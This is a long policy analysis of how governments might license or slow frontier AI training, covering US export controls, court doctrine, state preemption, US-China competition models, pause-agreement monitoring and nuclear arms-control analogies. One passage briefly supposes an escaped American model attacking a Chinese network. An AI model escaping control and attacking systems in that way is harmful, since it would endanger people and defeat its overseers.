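For 18 days, Anthropic needed a government licence to let foreigners use two of its models, and it got the requirement lifted by making commitments. In that narrow sense, the executive licensed frontier AI. In late June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI had planned no such restriction but agreed. The request was not legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused one. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, observes that "voluntary" frameworks may in practice need coercive tools. It also notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, so a successful review gave Anthropic little protection.

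This improvised system lacks the features a licence would need to curb the race between developers. It has no published threshold, applies to one company at a time and restricts access rather than training. Anthropic could have continued developing Fable 5's successor throughout the suspension, at least with its American staff. The order delayed one developer's income and gave its competitors an opening, but it was not designed to slow anyone's research.

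Trahan described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight." Ball complained that the conditions for approval "change constantly" and that not even the administration knew what they were. He was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in predictable rules, but critics without that interest reached similar conclusions. A War on the Rocks article recommends creating an AI security review agency by statute, with purpose-built emergency powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* attributes the government's "ad hoc legal contortions" to the lack of a federal framework.

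The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route. Any official, including the president, who wanted to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to use the bill's emergency orders. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. But an official who cited a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might still be able to use export law.

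### Licensing without a new law

Export law is the most obvious basis for licensing training without new legislation. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A future president could apply a similar requirement to unfinished models. Denying foreign nationals access to those models could seriously disrupt a training run, because frontier developers employ many of them.

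Such a licence would control who works on a model more than how fast the company trains it. A developer with enough American researchers could keep training without one. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of government agencies. The exemption makes the act quick to use, but gives a company little protection from an official who wants to punish it.

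The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the president authority over training itself. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also lets a president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An administration could argue that this includes computing power and ration how much of it companies use for capability research. This would be close to the compute minimums that the AI Futures Project proposed. But no president has used the act that way, and its main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

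A third statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use it to block a foreign investor or a foreign purchase of computing power, but it would be a poor basis for controlling an American company that trains a model on its own computers in the United States.

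A president who based a general licence on these laws would probably face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Requiring permission for every frontier training run seems to be such a decision, and none of the three statutes mentions it. Judges tend to defer more when a president invokes national security, so a short emergency halt might survive, but a permanent authority needs its own law.

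Congress may also be unable to make that authority independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, because the commission exercises executive power. A commission that licensed AI training would also exercise executive power, so a president could replace its members with people who favoured faster development or disliked a particular company. The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by giving the main decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can already dismiss.

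This strengthens the case for writing the speed limit into the law. A president who can replace the regulators can change their policy within weeks, but would need Congress to change a limit set by statute. A president who opposed the limit could still neglect to enforce it, unless the law let someone else, such as a state attorney general, sue to enforce it.

### The First Amendment

Some opponents of licensing would challenge it as censorship. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks. If the code developers write and the text their models produce are both speech, a training licence could resemble a requirement to get a book approved before writing it.

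This argument has some precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse them. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The opinion is therefore not binding, but it shows how judges might react to a vague licensing scheme.

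The usual reply is that the government may regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order concerned the program's function, not any message it conveyed. A training licence triggered by the amount of computation used would apply regardless of the views expressed in a model's output. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), such a law can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. Preventing a catastrophe should easily qualify as an important interest.

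The reply is strongest for a plain limit on pace, such as a cap on the share of computing power used for capability research. It is weaker if an authority refuses a licence because of what a model might tell people. The FRONTIER Act falls between these cases because the catastrophic risks it covers include a model giving weapons advice that is not publicly available. A judge might see this as a restriction on dangerous assistance or on information.

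A licence's procedures would also affect whether courts uphold it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks because it did not depend on what people meant to say, gave officials adequate standards and allowed their decisions to be challenged in court. A licence with fixed numbers and a right of appeal would have a good chance of passing that test. If a court instead treated a suspension as censorship of content, the 45 days without ordinary judicial review could be a problem, because *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required film censors to go to court promptly. No court has yet ruled on a licence for AI training, so these predictions rest on only distantly related cases.

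### State laws and the fight over preemption

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but none of these laws requires a licence to train a model or limits the pace of development. SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

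A state could try to go further, but training is easy to move. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, but many of their data centres are elsewhere. California could instead require a licence from any company that sells AI to Californians, and few developers would want to give up those customers. The companies would argue in court that California was regulating training in other states, such as Texas, and the Constitution limits how much a state may burden trade with other states.

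Congress could remove even this possibility through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. One attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

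The White House has had more success by lobbying legislators. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House sent a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state Senate. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and the majority leader who received the letter are both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

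In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed blocking state laws on AI development for three years as part of a much larger draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States could still have regulated how people used AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the draft's audit and transparency requirements would also have expired after three years. Developers would therefore not have kept their protection from state laws after those duties ended.

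The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, would block fewer kinds of state law but has no time limit. It would bar new state obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill targets. The audit clause also covers any requirement, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, to obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of training a model. The bill would therefore probably stop a state from creating a training licence that relied on outside assessment, and it would not create a federal one.

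### One rule or many

Supporters of a single federal rule, including the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), want to avoid a patchwork of state requirements. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), worries that states will define AI products differently and that smaller businesses will struggle to comply. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that this figure depends on the association's assumptions.

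The worry about small businesses has little bearing on frontier laws, which apply to a few companies with large legal departments. Those companies could comply with several similar state laws by following the strictest. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger when the laws conflict. Schruers gives the example of laws that require age verification while restricting the personal information needed for it.

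Defenders of state regulation mainly fear a weak federal rule that prevents anyone from adopting a stronger one. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Under preemption, a company that wants lenient rules would have to win over only one legislature and one regulator. Capturing the federal regulator would help it much less if strong state laws were still in force.

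States can also respond sooner. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy, and objects to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The objection is stronger against the July bill, whose freeze has no end. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

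Trahan's November 2026 revision adopts "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Butler favours a similar approach, in which Congress would match the strongest state protections. But it can be hard to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state law that makes developers publish detailed accounts of their safeguards may help both outside researchers and attackers find weaknesses. Courts would have to settle such cases, leaving companies uncertain in the meantime.

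A federal floor, which states can exceed, works well for audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, because stricter rules in one state give a company's rivals little advantage. It works less well for a limit on the pace of capability research. If California allowed developers to use 5% of their computing power for this research and the federal limit were 10%, a developer outside California's reach could overtake the others. The limit on pace should therefore be the same throughout the country, and Congress would be justified in preempting stricter state limits once it had set a federal one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act could preempt state limits without setting a federal one, which would leave developers free to race and make it harder for any state to slow them.

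## Whether rival countries would accept one authority

Opponents of a national limit on the pace of AI development argue that it would hand America's lead to China. The strength of this objection depends on how long that lead is and how much of China's progress comes from American work.

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are the group's own judgements, but the first agrees with independent measurements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch scores models on a common index and measures how long the best Chinese model takes to match a score an American model has already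 reached. The gap has ranged from about 4 to 14 months. Mozilla put the lag for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, at a little over four months.

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the index shows. The estimate that China would need a year to catch up is much less certain, because no leading country has ever halted, so nobody has been able to measure how long catching up takes.

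### Less to copy

The catch-up time is longer than the lead because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. They train on the answers of American models and use methods that American researchers discovered. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances by a points a month through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by copying. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

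T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Suppose that both countries advance by 5 points a month and the follower is six months, or 30 points, behind. The follower gets 1 of its 5 points from its own research and 4 from copying, so δ is 4/30, or about 13%. When the leader stops, the follower at first continues at 5 points a month, but copying adds less as the gap shrinks. It adds only 2 points a month when the gap is 15 points, and almost nothing near the end. The follower therefore catches up after about 12 months, instead of the 6 it would take at a constant 5 points a month.

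Gan also uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to infer how much of the follower's progress must come from copying. If catching up takes a year, the share is about 94% for a lead of four months, 80% for six months, 70% for seven months (Epoch's average) and 58% for eight months. All of these shares depend on the one-year guess. If Chinese developers relied entirely on their own research, they would close a six-month gap in six months, and the objection to a national limit would be much stronger.

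The AI Futures Project therefore replies that slower American work would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. American companies are also far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they improved their security while holding back, they might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This is a good argument for a licence that requires strong security as well as a limit on pace, because a company with more time will not necessarily use it to improve security. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. The simulations do not account for the cost of either measure.

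A follower that copies less can still narrow the gap. If the leader in the example slowed to 3 points a month instead of stopping, the gap would shrink from 30 points towards 15, where the follower would also advance 3 points a month. The leader would stay ahead, but if it later had to halt in an emergency, it would have only about eight months before the follower caught up.

### A national limit while the rival races

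In a fuller version of the model, AI speeds up research, and a country that races endangers everyone. Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because the winner can then protect the world. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%.

The common rule in Gan's model of domestic competition sets capability research at 0.06% of computing power, which would let the foreign follower overtake in less than 14 months. To keep its lead to the end, the leading country has to use at least 0.85%. At that share the risk is still 72%, because the follower continues to race. The risk falls to 57% at a share of 2.5%, and to 41% under a rule that combines 5% for capability research with 25% for safety. In this model, a national limit can therefore remove almost half of the risk without any concession from China.

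A badly chosen limit can increase the risk of catastrophe. A risk ceiling raises the probability from 80% to 97%, and a ban on using recent models for AI research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower can catch up when models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project would like delay to come late, but late delay seems much safer under an international agreement than under a national rule.

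### Regulating use and regulating development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that any government can restrain frontier AI development (*Regulating AI Development*, Hoover Institution working paper, 2026). He does not object to rules on how hospitals, lenders or police forces use AI, which a government can enforce where the AI is used, whoever built the model. Development is different because a capability that one country forbids may still appear in another. In his view, people who speak simply of "regulating AI" make controls on development look feasible by pointing to controls on use.

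He gives three reasons for his pessimism. First, nuclear weapons programmes leave physical traces, and even biological ones leave some, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a sudden vaccination campaign. He argues that AI development leaves none, and that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". An open democracy's compliance would be visible, while an authoritarian state could comply or not as it pleased. Second, countries tend to abandon commitments that become burdensome, and those that gave up AI would lose military power as well as income. Third, AI benefits far more people than nuclear weapons do, and oncologists, farmers and software developers would all press a government to end its restraint.

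The claim about traces is true of small models and of copies, but not of frontier training, which takes thousands of chips and megawatts of power. Koonin's comparison of training to weather forecasting is stronger. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is but not what its chips are doing, so foreign inspectors would need to go inside. The argument about beneficiaries is also weaker than it seems, because a limit on training leaves existing models in use. An oncologist, for example, could keep using the current tool while waiting for a better one.

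His point about self-interest is the hardest to answer, but it would lose some force if governments came to fear their own AI systems. Giving up a bomb mainly reduces the danger to other states, whereas slowing AI developers may also protect a state from losing control of its own systems. The paper gives this motive little attention, and it is uncertain how strongly Washington or Beijing feels it.

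Koonin would have American developers keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. He would also strengthen defences, fund research into how models work, and seek narrow agreements, such as one against AI built to design biological weapons. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and he calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". But a Chinese adviser could say the same of regulation that slows only China. If both governments followed this advice, their AI industries would be better documented, but the race would continue.

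### One model under several authorities

Governments already claim considerable control over foreign AI, mostly through access to their markets. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

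These rules apply to any company in the world that places its model on the European market. A developer can avoid them by giving up its European customers. The Act also exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and it does not cover military systems.

China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 *Interim Measures*, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Developers must use lawful sources of training data and prevent prohibited output, such as calls to overthrow the state. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

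The US government has refused to adopt binding limits on training. Koonin notes that even the voluntary testing order of June 2026 replaced a more ambitious draft that President Trump had withdrawn. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

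| Authority | What brings a model under its control | What it can do | Does it license training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Sale or release in the EU | Evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it, fine the company | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A service for the public in mainland China | Require assessment, registration and removal of content; have a foreign service blocked | No |
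| US Commerce Department | Export, including access by foreigners | Require a licence for that access | No |

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It wants to sell the model in Paris and, through a local partner, in a consumer app in Shanghai. The European Commission receives a notification and can examine the company's safety tests. The Chinese authorities check, among other things, how the model answers political questions. California requires a published safety framework, and the Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access, as it did with Fable 5. If the model failed all of these reviews, the company would lose many customers, but it would still own a finished model that it could use to start work on the next one.

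Market access could become a stronger tool if several large economies refused any model from an unlicensed training run, much as Trager and colleagues propose. Europe could adopt such a rule alone. But the exclusion would also hurt European users, and it would not deter a government that wanted the model for its own army.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under a single international authority. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, including the supply of uranium, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities.

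The plan drew on a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which concluded that inspection alone could not hold back rival national programmes. Inspectors would always have to guess whether a country's legitimate plant had a secret purpose, whereas if only the authority could run such plants, the existence of a national one would prove a violation. A similar argument favours a joint international AI project over a system of licences.

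Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan. Countries would first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and a system of control would follow. Only the United States had bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and accepted limits on its research while the United States kept its bombs until the controls worked. If that plan had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviets might not have.

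Inspection caused trouble for the same reason. The Americans thought a ban would be worthless without inspection, while Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as spies and ownership by an international body as an intrusion into their economy. The Soviets also had a secret weapons programme to protect.

The remaining dispute was over the veto. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in almost any international body, so giving up the veto would have let its opponents decide when to punish it. On 30 December 1946, the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic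 bomb in August 1949.

The plan might have failed even on better terms, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have been willing to stop it. Still, all three disputes would arise again in talks about AI. A freeze at present capabilities would require China to stop while it is behind. Inspectors who can verify a training run can also learn from it. And neither China nor the United States is likely to accept punishment by a body in which the other has more allies.

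### Safeguards without a world licensor

Later nuclear agreements required less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, neither owns nor licenses power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any, and they let the IAEA check that none of their nuclear material goes missing. In return, they may have civil nuclear technology.

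The agency bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a country could turn material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one weapon, within about a month. The agency cannot punish anyone, so if its board finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where the same five nuclear powers have a veto.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty is only partly responsible for the low number, since American security guarantees and pressure also persuaded allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up pursuing nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Iraq ran a secret programme beside its inspected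 sites. The programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991, and its discovery led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider powers to look for undeclared activity. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to restrain the countries already racing, which is its most important limit as a model for AI. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. A series of agreements between the two governments eventually reduced those arsenals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to watch each other, without a third party licensing either side. New START, the last of these treaties to limit long-range weapons, expired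 in February 2026.

AI would be harder to safeguard than plutonium in several respects. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little in decades, so the agency can keep the same threshold, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year. An inspector who weighs a stock of plutonium will notice if some has been stolen, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched. Reactor fuel also needs further enrichment or reprocessing before it can go into a weapon, whereas the same AI model can write software for a bank or attack one.

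Koonin concludes from such differences that there can be "No IAEA for AI". That is probably right for finished models, but it goes too far for the largest training runs, because inspectors can count the chips they use. An AI agency might therefore monitor how a few countries build new systems, but it could not keep an inventory of the systems that already exist.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

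A mutual pause would let the United States stop for longer than it could alone. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leader reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a one-year pause by both countries reduces it to 27%. The added benefit of a mutual pause comes mostly from the second year, which the leader could not risk alone. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish makes both safe. If the follower still finishes its own, less careful programme, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, so an agreement would also have to cover what happens when the pause ends.

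Gan models when two governments would keep such an agreement by giving each a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances and gets away with it receives 3.2, and the other receives 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and both get 1. Let q be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating then brings q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average, which is no better than 2.5 once q reaches 32%. Monitoring that catches only a third of breaches in time is therefore enough to deter cheating.

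"In time" means before the cheater catches up with the country it is deceiving. A follower that starts cheating when the pause begins takes 12 months to do this. But both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme launched later would catch up faster, even if the visible gap between them has not changed. Inspectors must therefore find later breaches sooner, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time available to respond (months) | Average time to discovery needed (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
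|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Neither country will pay for the monitoring needed at month 24, because each could get a payoff of 1 by racing instead. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement is worthwhile for only 10.9 months. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because both countries would have more to lose by breaking it.

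Parity makes the problem worse. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies on its own research, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement with it is possible. A follower that expects to do badly in an open race also gains less from waiting out a pause in the hope of better conditions. If the leader could expect 55% of the eventual control instead of half, the agreement would last only 10.8 months. A treaty that seemed to preserve American superiority would have a weakness similar to the one Gromyko saw in Baruch's plan.

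Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The decline itself is more robust, because it comes from the growth of computing power during the pause. It is a serious problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop the decline in the model, though it would considerably harm customers. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power that builds up unused could fuel a very fast race if the agreement broke down, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

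Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement easier. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with the simulation's own, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. Racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts until about month ten.

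Deterrence is also a lower standard than many supporters of a pause would want. It may be acceptable if cheating only shifts the balance of power, but not if one secret project could kill everyone. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find a breach within about five months on average. By the same formula, this takes more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

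### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not a limit on training. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called the continuing talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

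US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. Shared tests would be useful groundwork, since two governments can't limit a capability they measure differently. An incident channel could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking an escaped American model's attack on a Chinese network for a deliberate strike.

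Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Baruch and Gromyko both thought promises of this kind were inadequate, though they disagreed about what should back them up.

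Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in the week of the summit. Such controls make it harder to present a bargain in Beijing as one between equals. According to the same report, Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Shenzhen.

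China has been more willing to endorse international rules in general terms. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is ready to continue the bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and supporting a UN process commits it to little until somebody proposes one with inspectors.

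The two governments set the next round for 27 November, within the promised deadline, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report published beforehand. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or produced anything. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would give both countries a common standard for finished models but leave each free to train the next one as fast as it could.
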